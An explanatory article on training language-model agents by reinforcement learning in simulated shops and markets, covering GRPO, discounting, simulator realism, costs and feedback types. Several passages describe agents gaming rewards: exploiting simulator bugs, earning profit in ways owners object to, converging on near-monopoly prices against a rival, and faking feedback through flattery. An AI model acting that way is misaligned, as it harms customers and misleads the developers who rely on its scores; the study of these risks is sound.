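# Training language-model agents in simulated markets: what the feedback can teach, and where simulators mislead

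## How an agent learns from a simulated market

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, joined to tools that turn its text into actions such as changing a price or ordering stock. Developers can improve such an agent through practice by putting it in charge of an artificial shop or trading account for some simulated weeks and recording what it earns. They then adjust the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make the choices behind the better results more likely. This general method, called reinforcement learning, requires an environment to act in and a numerical score for the results, but no worked answers to copy.

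Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and the research firm SemiAnalysis notes that it produced the programs that mastered chess and Go. Economists have also applied it to markets. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) cites work from 2020 in which simple learning programs set prices against one another, and work from 2025 on programs that traded. Those programs kept a table with one number for each combination of situation and action, and could not read or write text. Developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models to make their answers suit people better, and later, beginning with OpenAI's model o1, to mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments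 in the following year.

### Policy, environment, rollout, reward

In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to haggle in a market small enough to analyze in detail. One seller has three products and faces three buyers. Each buyer will buy at most one product and has a private maximum price for each. The seller can send up to seven messages in total, with no more than three to any one buyer.

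The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here it is the language model with its current weights, which writes the next message and the next offer based on the catalogue, its own costs, the conversation so far and the number of messages left. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, which here means the buyers, their limits, and the bookkeeping that closes sales and counts down messages. After each action the environment returns an *observation*, the part of the situation the agent can see, which never includes the buyers' limits. A *rollout* is one complete run (many papers write "episode"), and the *reward* is the number that training tries to increase.

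In one rollout the products were video recorders, and all three buyers opened by bidding below cost on the cheapest. The seller rejected the first buyer's bid of $40. It then quoted that buyer $160 for a recorder that had cost it $55.99 and $230 for a more expensive one, and accepted a counter-offer of $140 for the former. The buyer would have paid up to $147.60, so the seller could have earned $7.60 more. The reward is the seller's profit divided by the profit it would make by selling everything at list price. Here that maximum was $277.91, so the $84.01 earned on this sale adds about 0.30. Breaking a rule, for instance by quoting a price below cost, ends the rollout with a reward of −1. The formula doesn't directly reward haggling technique or working out which buyer wants which recorder, so if the agent learns these skills, it does so because they increase its profit.

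### Simulated, replayed and live markets

A *simulator* is a program that imitates how part of the world responds to actions. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as a function from the current state of the economy to an action, and the simulator as a function from the current state and whatever intervenes in it to the next state. Running the two in alternation moves the simulated economy forward in time.

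A *sandbox* is a sealed-off place where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. People often use the word to mean a simulator, but a sandbox need not simulate anything. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the agent edits real code in a repository with a failing test, and the tests really run. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) puts a simulator inside a sandbox. Its online clothes shop runs on real commerce software, sealed in a container, while a program simulates the customers.

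Environments also differ in whether the market reacts to the agent. In a *replayed market*, prices follow a historical recording regardless of what the agent does. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had agents trade through three past periods of the US stock market, a rally, a bear market and a crash, and their trades had no effect on prices. The haggling buyers form a *responsive market*, because a buyer may leave if the agent quotes too high a price.

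A *live market* has real money or real customers. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 user-funded accounts in which language-model agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. The same laboratory's next system ran mostly on "paper" accounts, which hold pretend money but follow prices as they happen. As in a live market, nobody knows the prices in advance, but the agent's orders never reach the market, so they can't affect prices any more than they could in a recording.

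### Once round the training loop

StoreBench shows the whole loop at a realistic size. Each rollout starts by resetting the shop to a fixed opening position, with 18 months of past orders, about 2,500 customers, and some unfinished business for the agent to handle. The agent reads an instruction addressed to the shop's operator. The training tasks, such as *cash-crunch* and *final-clearance*, last 7 to 15 simulated days.

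The agent then acts through 29 tools, which let it do things like ship an order, refund a return, change a price, look up a supplier or buy stock. Every call except a status check uses one operation from a small allowance, so reading a sales report uses as much of it as shipping a parcel. When the allowance runs out or the agent chooses to stop, the simulator moves the clock forward by half a day. It draws new orders from a hidden model of demand that depends on price, season, each product line's popularity and whether it is in stock. Supplier prices drift, and in some tasks scripted rivals take customers from a shop that prices badly. The agent sees only its own sales and whatever the platform announces. It then gets a new allowance and continues.

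At the end of the run, the environment fines the shop for orders it should have shipped but didn't, counts leftover stock at salvage value, and calculates the reward. Growth in net assets makes up 70% of the reward, scaled so that a do-nothing script scores zero and the best script scores one. Another 20% is for prompt shipping and proper refunds, and the last 10% is for taking part.

The last step is to update the model's weights. At each training step, Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran the agent six times from each of five starting situations and used those 30 rollouts to adjust the weights. After 36 steps and 1,080 rollouts, they tested the agent on eleven longer tasks that were not used in training. The average score of their model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of runs that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%. Most of the gain came from shipping on time and dealing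 with returns. The trained agent still did little repricing or restocking, and it scored below a simple checklist script on all eleven tasks. These results come from a single training run with a single model, and the researchers changed the run's settings by hand during training.

The connection between training software and simulator is fairly standard by now. OpenEnv, an open-source interface that its maintainers describe in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), reduces the exchange to two commands, one to start a rollout and one to submit an action. The second returns an observation, a reward and a flag for whether the rollout is over. The training software can therefore handle a word game and a simulated clothes shop in the same way.

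### From profits to weight changes

Is a profit of 35 good? In a quiet month it may be poor, and in a crash it may be excellent. An older and still common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), answers with a second network, usually about as large as the agent itself, that learns to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, introduced a cheaper answer: run the agent several times from the same start and compare each result with the group's average. This is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. Each rollout gets a score, its *advantage*:

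advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Say four rollouts from the same opening position earn 20, 35, 50 and 15. The mean is 30. The squared differences from it are 100, 25, 400 and 225, which average 187.5, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of about 13.7. (Here the average is over all four rollouts, as in the version of the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Some software divides by three instead, which shrinks every advantage a little.)

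| Rollout | Earned | Difference from mean | Advantage | Effect on the choices made in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −10 | −0.73 | less likely |
| 2 | 35 | +5 | +0.37 | slightly more likely |
| 3 | 50 | +20 | +1.46 | much more likely |
| 4 | 15 | −15 | −1.10 | much less likely |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The update raises the probability of the tokens that the agent wrote in rollouts 2 and 3, in the situations where it wrote them, and lowers the probability of those in rollouts 1 and 4. The further a rollout's advantage is from zero, the larger the change. In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a silly purchase in rollout 3 as much as the clever price that made the money. This crude method can work because silly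 purchases appear more often in bad rollouts than in good ones, so over hundreds of groups the updates make them less likely.

Two methods keep training from changing the model's weights too abruptly. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved a set distance from its value when the agent wrote the token. The other method penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy, though developers often omit this penalty. Raghuvanshi and colleagues omitted it, and by the end of training 19% of their agent's messages were in an emphatic, sometimes garbled style, compared with under 1% before training. They suggest restoring the penalty for longer runs.

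Because the advantage is relative, the agent can learn even when every rollout loses money. If all four results were 100 lower, every rollout would make a loss, but the advantages would be the same. If all four earn the same amount, however, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This happened in StoreBench. The official score counts any result below the do-nothing script as zero, and the untrained model was nearly always below it, so the rollouts in a group scored alike. The first four training steps produced no learning signal. The researchers then let the training reward go negative, which ranked bad shops against worse ones, and the model began to learn. Barber and Denain's interviewees have the same worry about tasks in general, and several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task.

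A wrong profit figure in the group does more harm than a missing one. Suppose the software running rollout 3, the best of the group, had crashed at the last moment and reported a profit of zero. The mean would fall to 17.5 and the standard deviation to 12.5, and the rollout's advantage would go from +1.46 to −1.40. The update would then push the agent away from its best attempt. Sergio Paniego, one of the OpenEnv maintainers, found this fault in a project that trained a model to paint watercolours with code, where a timeout counted as a terrible painting. He removed those attempts from the group. Trading also involves a lot of luck, which can mislead the agent in the same way. In Wang's replayed markets, repeating a run with only the random seed changed moved the final return by 5.2 percentage points on average.

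### Crediting an action with what came later

One score for a whole rollout ignores timing. A price cut on day ten cannot have caused the profits of day three, yet it shares the credit for them. The usual repair is to give each action its *return-to-go*, the profit of its own period plus all later profits, with later ones counting for less:

return-to-go = profit now + γ × next period's profit + γ² × the profit after that + …

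The discount factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count when an action is credited. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every day of delay. If a shop pays 40 for stock on Monday, then takes 30 from selling it on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, buying the stock gets a credit of 20 with γ = 1. With γ = 0.9 the credit is −40 + 27 + 24.3 = 11.3, so buying is still worthwhile. With γ = 0.5 it is −17.5, and with γ = 0 it is −40. An agent trained at γ = 0 will therefore learn not to restock. More practice does not help, because in every rollout buying stock still gets a negative credit and doing nothing gets a credit of zero.

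Tran and Yu ran close to a pure test of this. Their agent, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, set prices against a scripted rival that always charged whatever the agent had charged the period before. Undercutting this rival wins customers for one period, after which the rival is just as cheap and both earn less. The researchers trained the agent by GRPO in groups of eight sessions of 16 periods each, once with γ = 0.9 and once with γ = 0. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would choose, the first agent ended at 1.01 and the second at 0.02. The patient agent earned 1.51 times the competitive profit, the impatient one 1.07 times. A model nearly three times the size split the same way in training. (The patient outcome is the worse one for customers.)

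A discount well above zero can still harm training if the reward is raw cash flow. Raghuvanshi and colleagues point out that their simulated shop charges the agent for stock on delivery and the agent recovers the money only through later sales, so an agent maximizing discounted cash flow does best by selling its stock and not reordering. For such training, they provide a different running reward that counts unsold stock at its salvage value. Buying stock then brings neither a large penalty nor a bonus, and the agent is rewarded when the goods sell.

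### Changing the weights or keeping notes

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, distinguishes two meanings of "self-improving agent". What a model writes depends on its weights and on its context, which is everything it is given to read, such as instructions, notes and saved procedures. Experience can change either. GRPO, as described so far, changes the weights. Alternatively, the agent can keep the same weights, write down what it learned, and be shown those notes next time.

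An agent can learn from a simulated market without any change to its underlying model, by keeping notes. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) has agents trade three practice rounds in a simulated asset market, then prompts each one to say whether it bought above fundamental value or sold below it, and to write rules for itself in a file that it will see in the real rounds. The agents in *TradeWar* (2026) keep files on their trading partners. If a partner fails to deliver, the partner's reliability rating can drop and the agent's later plans can shift towards someone else.

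Notes can greatly improve an agent's performance without changing its weights. *SimplEvo*, the method in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), lets a model revise a short page of lessons after each practice episode, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score on a robotics benchmark from 46.7% to 81.7%. Weaker models also improved when given the same page, whereas weight updates cannot easily be shared between models in this way. But notes go stale and pile up. *Hippo* (2026) found that an agent that simply accumulates lessons improves for a while, then declines, and eventually does worse than with no memory at all, because bad lessons continue to mislead it.

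Some systems do both. *ENGRAM* (2026) trains written lessons into the model's weights, then compares the updated model without notes to the old model with them before removing the written versions. Notes are also useful within a single long run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It needed a notes tool because the shop's full history would not fit in the text it could read at once.

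If an agent does better in its tenth simulated month because it is reading its own notes, it got useful information from the market, but this doesn't show that training it on profit with a method like GRPO would have produced a better policy.

### Training in a simulator and testing in one

The same simulator can be used to train a model or to test it, and most published work on language models running shops only tests them. *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) put four freely downloadable models in charge of a simulated Indian neighbourhood shop for 30 days and measured profit as the change in net worth from the first day to the last. A scripted shopkeeper made 103,434 rupees. The best model averaged 13,683, and two of the four did worse than a shop with no manager. The models' weights were never updated, so the results don't show whether training on a thousand rollouts in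 the same shop would have made them decent shopkeepers.

A model can receive market feedback without being trained on it. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes code for picking Chinese shares, receives the code's simulated results for 2022 and 2023, and then freezes one strategy for a test on 2024. The model may use the feedback to improve its code, but its weights do not change. None of the nine models beat an equal-weighted holding of the market in 2024.

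Barber and Denain describe another use of environments, which is partway to training by reward. Developers collect the successful rollouts from an environment and train a model to imitate them. This requires only one good run, whereas GRPO needs several runs with different scores.

After training, an agent also needs to be tested on tasks it has not practised. On the StoreBench training tasks, the agent's official score rose from 0.22 in the first few steps to 0.61 in the last ones, but it scored only 0.373 on eleven tasks it had not practised. Those tasks are longer, which makes the scores harder to compare directly, but the training curve alone would still have given too favourable a picture. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also tested seven leading models on the same eleven tasks, and the best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.700. That score is not directly comparable with the trained agent's 0.373,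 because the two tests used different harnesses (the software that passes text and tool calls between model and shop) and the trained agent's harness cut it off after 150 turns. The fair comparison is with the same model before training.

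## The argument for simulators, premise by premise

After 1,080 practice runs, the StoreBench agent ran a shop better than before, but still worse than a simple script did. People who favour simulators expect much more from them than this, largely because of a general worry about what is left for AI systems to learn from.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the broadest version of the case. They argue that developers have nearly used up the human writing that can still improve a strong model, and that data produced by a fixed procedure helps only until the model outgrows it. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps getting new material because it reaches new situations as it gets stronger.

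Silver and Sutton also want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happens after the agent acts. If an expert instead scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Their candidate measures include profit, sales and stocks, as well as exam results and energy consumption.

The start-up Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies, wants to supply such experience through simulated workplaces. When Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced the company, they promised simulations of "the full scope of what people do at their jobs". Six weeks later, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compared the shortage of such environments to having only the text of 1980 to train GPT-4. They concede that reinforcement learning currently makes a model good at the tasks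 it practises and not much else, but they blame the data and expect richer, more varied environments to produce general skill. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate that this would take roughly 10,000 years of work, measured by how long people would need for the same tasks. The mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek's R1 model come to about six years.

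Redwood Research, in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, thinks a rapid improvement in environments is unlikely to push AI progress above its existing trend.

Han and colleagues apply the idea to whole economies. An agent would rehearse in a simulated economy before acting in the real one. Developers would then put the improved agents back into the simulation as its households, firms and banks. This should make the simulation more realistic, and so a better place to train the next agents.

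The last claim is specific to markets. An environment *saturates* when agents do so well in it that their results no longer distinguish them and they learn nothing more from it. In *Environments for intelligence that adapts*, the start-up E.env promises that its product, a set of training environments derived from market data, won't saturate. "Markets do not saturate", it writes, because successful trading makes them more efficient, which removes the opportunity the trader was exploiting.

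### The five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument for training an agent on simulated profit. Put together, it needs five premises.

1. **Practice in a simulator is cheap, safe and repeatable.** If it isn't, developers may as well let the agent learn in a real market.
2. **Market feedback tracks skill.** If profit is mostly luck, the updates reinforce lucky choices as readily as good ones, and more practice may not help. ("The kinds of feedback a market can supply" tests this premise.)
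3. **The simulator is realistic enough.** If it isn't, the agent gets good at running a business in a market that doesn't exist. (See "Realism: whether simulated success carries over to real markets".)
4. **The agent learns the skill and not the simulator's flaws.** A simulator can be right about nearly everything and still fail here, because training pushes the agent towards whatever pays, including the one refund rule that the programmer got wrong. (See "Exploiting the simulator instead of learning the skill".)
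5. **What earns profit is what people want done.** If this is false, the training works and produces an agent that makes money in ways its owner or its customers would object to. (See "Deception and collusion that profit rewards".)

A failure of the fifth premise does more damage the better the other four hold, because an agent that cheats is a bigger problem when it is competent.

Silver and Sutton would probably not accept all five premises. They write that agents in an earlier "era of simulation" mastered board games, poker and video games but "did not leap the gap" to open-ended reality. The experience they have in mind comes mostly from the real world and lasts for years. On the fifth premise, they suggest letting users adjust the reward as they see its results, as people change each other's targets when someone starts gaming them. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

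### What practice costs

StoreBench illustrates how much time a simulator saves. Its training took 36 steps, each with 30 shops running for 7 to 15 simulated days. In real shops, the same training would take 252 to 540 days with all 30 open at once, or at least 20 years with only one. Most of those shops would also lose money, at least early on, because the untrained model rarely made a profit. GRPO also compares several attempts from the same starting position, and a real shop can't be reset to an earlier day's stock and customers. A developer could instead open several real shops on the same day, but they would differ in ways unrelated to the agent, and shops near each other would compete for customers.

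Practice is also safe while the agent stays inside the simulator, since no real supplier goes unpaid if a simulated shop goes bankrupt. This safety is a large part of what the industry sells. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn*, describes a San Francisco company that pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, so that agents can practise finance, accounting or customer support without touching real money or records.

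Running the practice still costs money, because the model has to write all those messages. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the cost of training on a hard software task of the kind they expected within a year. One attempt of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for Grok 4. DeepSeek trained R1 with groups of 64 attempts, which would bring the cost to $480. If a developer reuses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. This may overstate the cost for a company that trains its own model, because the calculation uses the price customers pay. The paper uses that price on the grounds that the company could have sold the same computing to customers.

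Building the environment is the other expense. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business and found that prices depend heavily on how closely the copy has to match the original. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, but a good replica of a complicated product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few cost $20,000, and buyers who want exclusive use pay four or five times as much. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

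Cheap environments are easy to find but often bad. One researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they have an AI write a copy of a website and don't check it much. Careful work takes longer. At Mechanize, an engineer typically spends about a week on a single task, and most of the effort goes into making the automatic grader fair. In the company's example of unfair grading, the model is told to push its finished work to the main branch and does so in its own copy of the project. The grader gives it zero because it checks only the original.

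A simulated market partly avoids this problem, because ordinary bookkeeping supplies the score. The hard part is instead simulating the customers and rivals, and the builder has less evidence to work from. Someone copying Slack can open Slack and see what a button does, but nobody can observe what 2,500 customers would have done at a price that was never charged.

Market simulators do have one real saving. Changing the random seed produces a new opening position, so an extra task costs almost nothing. But Erdil and colleagues are wary of tasks made this way, which they expect to be less varied and to give weaker reward signals than tasks built by hand. They predicted that AI companies would come to prefer fewer and more expensive tasks, because a poor task wastes the computing spent on it. A thousand random openings of one clothes shop are still one clothes shop, with one demand model behind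 it. (The same essay foresaw "mock e-commerce businesses" as training tasks within a few years. StoreBench arrived the next year.)

Investors have funded this work. Plato's $16 million round in October 2026 brought its total to $19 million. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a company that simulates whole firms, including their codebases, support tickets and email, and whose backers include people working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Bespoke is betting that better practice environments will matter more than bigger models. Stanciuc adds that Patronus AI raised $50 million in June and that micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for building similar environments. The funding is evidence of demand, but little evidence of how well the trained agents perform. Most of these products also simulate offices and their software, where the builder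 can look up the right behaviour.

Spending on environments is still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

So the first premise is true of running a simulator but only partly true of building one. It is also in tension with the third premise, because realism makes a replica expensive, and the cheapest simulators are likely to be the least like a market.

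### Chess rules and market models

An agent can learn a great deal in a human-made world such as chess. The rules define the game completely, so a program can play itself indefinitely without learning anything false about what a move does. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way and, as Silver and Sutton point out, found new strategies that changed how people play. Their other example, AlphaProof, proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks them. The designers could not have predicted what either program would find, but everything it found followed from correct rules.

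A market has no such page of rules, so a market simulator contains only what its builder put in. Suppose the builder of a simulated shop makes demand depend on price, season and stock, but leaves out word of mouth. If the agent ships a parcel late, it refunds that customer and nothing else happens. After a million simulated days, the agent will have learned very accurately what a late parcel costs when customers don't talk to each other, and more practice won't correct that figure for a market where they do.

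Closed simulators can still be useful. An agent can discover a reordering schedule that copes with slow suppliers, and the schedule may surprise the person who wrote the program. Such a schedule follows from delivery times and arithmetic, which a builder can get right. The StoreBench agent's gains were mostly in this clerical part of the job. But an agent will learn nothing about how shoppers would respond to an unfamiliar kind of offer if the model of demand leaves this out, and if the model includes a guess, the agent will learn the guess.

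Han and colleagues explain why economies are harder to describe formally than physical systems. Planets move the same way whatever people believe, but households, firms and banks act on what they expect. Their actions move prices, and the new prices change what they expect next. Regulators may then change the rules. A full description of a simulated economy therefore has to include every participant's beliefs, which balance sheets don't show, as well as the cash, stock and contracts.

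Their blueprint's remedy is a component that compares simulated histories with real data and corrects the simulation when it drifts. But in their survey of existing work, few systems have this kind of lasting correction, and few have participants that keep learning or institutions that change. Most existing systems rank lower on their six-level scale.

The proposed loop, in which trained agents return to populate the simulation, depends on that correction. Han and colleagues would return agents to the simulated economy as they become "more capable or behaviorally accurate", but these are different things. A trained agent that never panics is more capable than an ordinary investor and less like one. A simulated stock market filled with such agents will have fewer crashes than the real one, and the next agent to train there will not learn what a crash is like. Without real data to check against,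 the agents and the simulated economy could keep improving when measured against each other while both became less like any actual market.

Developers can at least make a closed environment harder. *EnvHarness* (Lee, 2026) presents software that analyzes an agent's runs, identifies a weakness and wraps the environment in extra components that target it, without changing the environment's underlying logic or its test of success. Across five benchmarks, the method raised scores on unseen tasks by up to 9.0 points. It also gave a better signal for reinforcement learning than the original environments did. In a simulated shop, similar software could repeatedly create cash shortages for an agent that handles them badly, but it would not add the gossip that the simulator lacks.

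### Whether a market can run out of lessons

The claim that markets never saturate seems to avoid these problems. If success makes the market harder, the agent always has something left to learn, and nobody has to build harder tasks. JonLuca's blog essay *Markets as the ultimate RL environment* gives the clearest account of the mechanism. An agent that finds a reliable exploit in a simulation can keep using it until someone changes the program, whereas trading on an opportunity in a real market uses it up.

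A small example shows what the mechanism needs. Say that a share reliably rises from $100 to $102 on Monday afternoons, and that every 1,000 shares bought beforehand push the buying price up by 50 cents for everyone. If traders buy Q thousand shares between them, then

profit per share = $2 − $0.50 × Q

If only one trader knows about this, their best choice is to buy 2,000 shares. That raises the price to $101 and leaves a profit of $1 a share, or $2,000 in total. When n traders know, and each chooses the best order given what the others are buying, the profit per share falls to $2 ÷ (n + 1).

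| Traders who know the pattern | Profit per share | Weekly profit for each trader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2,000 |
| 9 | $0.20 | $80 |
| 99 | $0.02 | $0.80 |

In a recording of the same Mondays, the agent's orders no longer move the price, so the second term in the formula disappears and the full $2 is available on every pass. Once the agent has found the pattern, it can learn nothing more about it from the recording. The same is true of a simulator with fixed rules. If its customers always overpay for red jackets, they will keep overpaying however many the agent sells them.

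E.env builds its tasks from "real market data". If that means a fixed archive, profitable trading inside the environment doesn't make any market more efficient, so the reason the company gives for non-saturation doesn't apply to its own product. An agent can still learn from an archive that patterns stop working, because real traders used up opportunities while the data was accumulating, but it will see the same patterns stop working on the same dates every time. The company could keep adding new prices, but these arrive only in real time, and a developer who waits for them loses the speed that made simulation attractive.

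The claim can hold in a live market or in a simulator whose rivals learn. AlphaZero trained against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was. A simulated market full of learning traders could stay difficult in the same way. But those traders would still operate under rules set by the simulator's builder, so the agent could keep finding new opponents to beat without learning anything new about customers.

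A market that keeps getting harder may still stop being useful for training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees might drop a task once the agent succeeds about 70% of the time. Competition should stop a market from becoming that easy, but the market could become too hard to learn from. In the last row of the table, there are 2 cents a share to be made, and an ordinary price movement will hide them completely. The rollouts in a group will then differ mainly by luck, so the updates will mainly reinforce the lucky ones. JonLuca accepts that the signal is very noisy and thinks an agent would learn to manage uncertainty from it. That could happen, but the essay reports no experiment in which it did.

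E.env hasn't published a full training run either. Such a run would have to show an agent improving over many updates and then doing better on unseen market data. Until someone produces one, non-saturation is a reasonable prediction about live markets but doesn't describe recorded ones well. JonLuca's essay opens with an old joke among people who write trading software, that a quick way to lose a million dollars is to let an agent learn from past prices and then trade with real money.

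### Practice without a score

A simulator can offer unlimited practice, but the agent still has to draw the right lessons from it. *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this in seven text games, including Minesweeper, Tetris, Snake and a chess-like puzzle. None is a market, though the closest is Trust Evolution, in which the agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with an opponent or cheat. The agent practised under lenient rules, such as extra lives or easier opponents, and the researchers then tested it under stricter ones. They hid the true score during practice, so the agent had to grade its own moves and learn without anything like a profit figure.

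In one experiment, the researchers changed the model's weights by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate moves it had graded highly. They dropped or corrected the moves it had graded low. This method is imitation of selected examples, not reinforcement learning. They tested the model once before training and at 19 points afterwards.

The model improved most in Trust Evolution. Its score started at 0 and was above 0 at 18 of the 19 later tests. It peaked at 30, but the average after training was only 8.7, so the peak overstates the improvement. In Snake, the model scored a point at three of the tests and then returned to zero. Its chess puzzle score rose slightly at the end, and its scores in Minesweeper, Tetris and an arithmetic game called Nullify stayed at zero.

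In Plants-vs-Zombies, a game about defending a garden, training lowered the model's score, and more of the same training didn't restore it. The untrained model scored 23. It scored 6 after the first update and at every later test. Shi and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including overfitting to the lenient practice games and bad self-grading, but don't settle on one.

The researchers also compared self-given grades with the true ones for 116,117 moves by seven larger commercial models. The two grades agreed on whether a move had earned anything 88% of the time in Plants-vs-Zombies, 67% in Trust Evolution and 50% in the chess puzzle, which is about the rate expected from tossing a coin. How accurately models graded their practice had almost no relation to how much they improved afterward (a correlation of −0.01).

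These larger models' weights didn't change, and they learned from what they read. Before each new game they saw either a record of their earlier games or their own summary of the lessons. GPT-5.5's average score on the chess puzzle was 0.02 with the record and 0.53 with the summary. In Plants-vs-Zombies the summary was worse, at 33.5 against 44.0 with the record. Each test had only three games, so small differences mean little. But the pattern makes sense, because a summary works when the lesson can be stated as a rule and fails when success depends on the zombies' exact positions.

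A simulated market would give the agent its true profit, which S3Gym deliberately withheld, and the StoreBench agent did improve on tasks it hadn't practised. But the damage in Plants-vs-Zombies is still a reason to test a trained agent on the skills it already had, as well as those it was meant to gain. For example, a shopkeeping agent that has learned to ship on time may have forgotten how to set prices.

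GPT-5.5 wrote one of the more successful summaries for the game Trust Evolution. Its advice was to always cheat when the payoffs consistently favoured cheating, which was sound under the game's rules. GPT-5.5 improved more on its starting score with this summary than with the full record of its games.

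## The kinds of feedback a market can supply

Unlike the S3Gym agents, an agent that trains on profit doesn't have to grade its own moves, because buyers and prices determine the result. JonLuca considers this the main attraction of markets, since it seems to remove the difficult job of designing a reward, such as deciding how many points a robot hand should get for a half-finished movement. But somebody still has to choose which market reward to use. The essay offers three, which can rank the same two traders differently. They are the present value of future earnings, profit, and the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts profit for risk. All three also depend a good deal on luck, which is the main threat to the second premise.

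### Market signals and other kinds of feedback

*Market feedback* is reward or information from buyers, sellers, prices or settled bets. The broadest kind is profit, or the final account balance. It reflects everything the agent did, including things nobody thought to check, but combines it all into one figure. An agent learns more about a single decision from a single sale, refusal or filled order. The $140 counter-offer for the video recorder, for instance, was evidence of that buyer's limit but not of whether the business was sound.

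Price movements can help train a model even if it never trades. *FinSMART* (2026) uses GRPO with a market-based reward to improve a model's reading of sentiment in financial news. The outcomes of bets can also train a model that doesn't trade. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on real events. The model gives a probability, and the reward depends on how close it was to what happened, as measured by the Brier score.

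An agent's rank against its rivals shows whether it did better than they did in the same conditions, but not by how much. Customers' stated reasons, such as "too expensive", are the only market signal that includes a cause for the customer's decision, though customers may be mistaken or just being polite.

Developers more often train language models on answer keys, human ratings, or scores from a *model grader*, a second language model that marks the first one's work.

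| Feedback | How often | Delay | Noise | How easily faked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit or final balance | Once a run, or daily | Days to months | High | Hard with real money, easier if the simulator's accounts have a flaw |
| Sale, refusal or filled order | After most offers | Seconds to days | Moderate | Easy, for instance by selling below cost |
| Price movement | Constantly | As long as the chosen horizon | Very high | Hard, unless the agent's orders move the price |
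| Outcome of a bet | Once a bet | Until the event | High | Hard, unless the agent can influence the event |
| Rank against rivals | Once a contest | Length of the contest | Lower if all face the same market | Possible through gambling or collusion |
| Customers' stated reasons | When customers give them | Short | Moderate | Fairly easy, through flattery or leading questions |
| Answer key | Every task | None | Very low | Hard, unless the answers leak |
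| Human rating | Every rated answer | Minutes to days | Moderate | Fairly easy, through a confident tone |
| Model grader | Every answer | Seconds | Low to moderate | Easy, once the agent finds what the grader likes |

An answer key gives the same answer the same mark every time, but in a market the same price can sell out the stock on a sunny Saturday and fail on a wet one. This random variation averages out over enough runs, while a model grader's errors may not. If the grader scores long answers too highly, it will do so in every run, and more training will make the agent's answers longer.

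A payment isn't always market feedback. In the freelance-work part of *EcoGym* (2026), a benchmark of simulated businesses, a language model grades the agent's work to determine whether the agent gets paid, so the income reflects the grader's verdict.

### Two meanings of "continuous"

People who recommend markets for training often call the feedback continuous. This can mean either a stream of results over time, such as a sales report every evening, or a graded score, such as a profit of $312, where a software test would return only pass or fail. Feedback can be continuous in one sense but not the other, as when a shop reports only "sold" or "not sold" every minute, or only a single profit figure at the end of the year.

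The stream helps with credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused a result. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) reviews a series of attempts to solve this problem and concludes that a reward based only on the outcome is too coarse for long tasks. *TRACE* (2026), a method for agents that search for answers, estimates how promising the run looks after every tool call and credits the call with the change in that estimate. A shop's books provide a rough version of this without a separate estimate. If the business is worth $1,000 on Monday evening, $990 on Tuesday evening and $1,030 on Wednesday evening, Tuesday is credited with −$10 and Wednesday with +$40.

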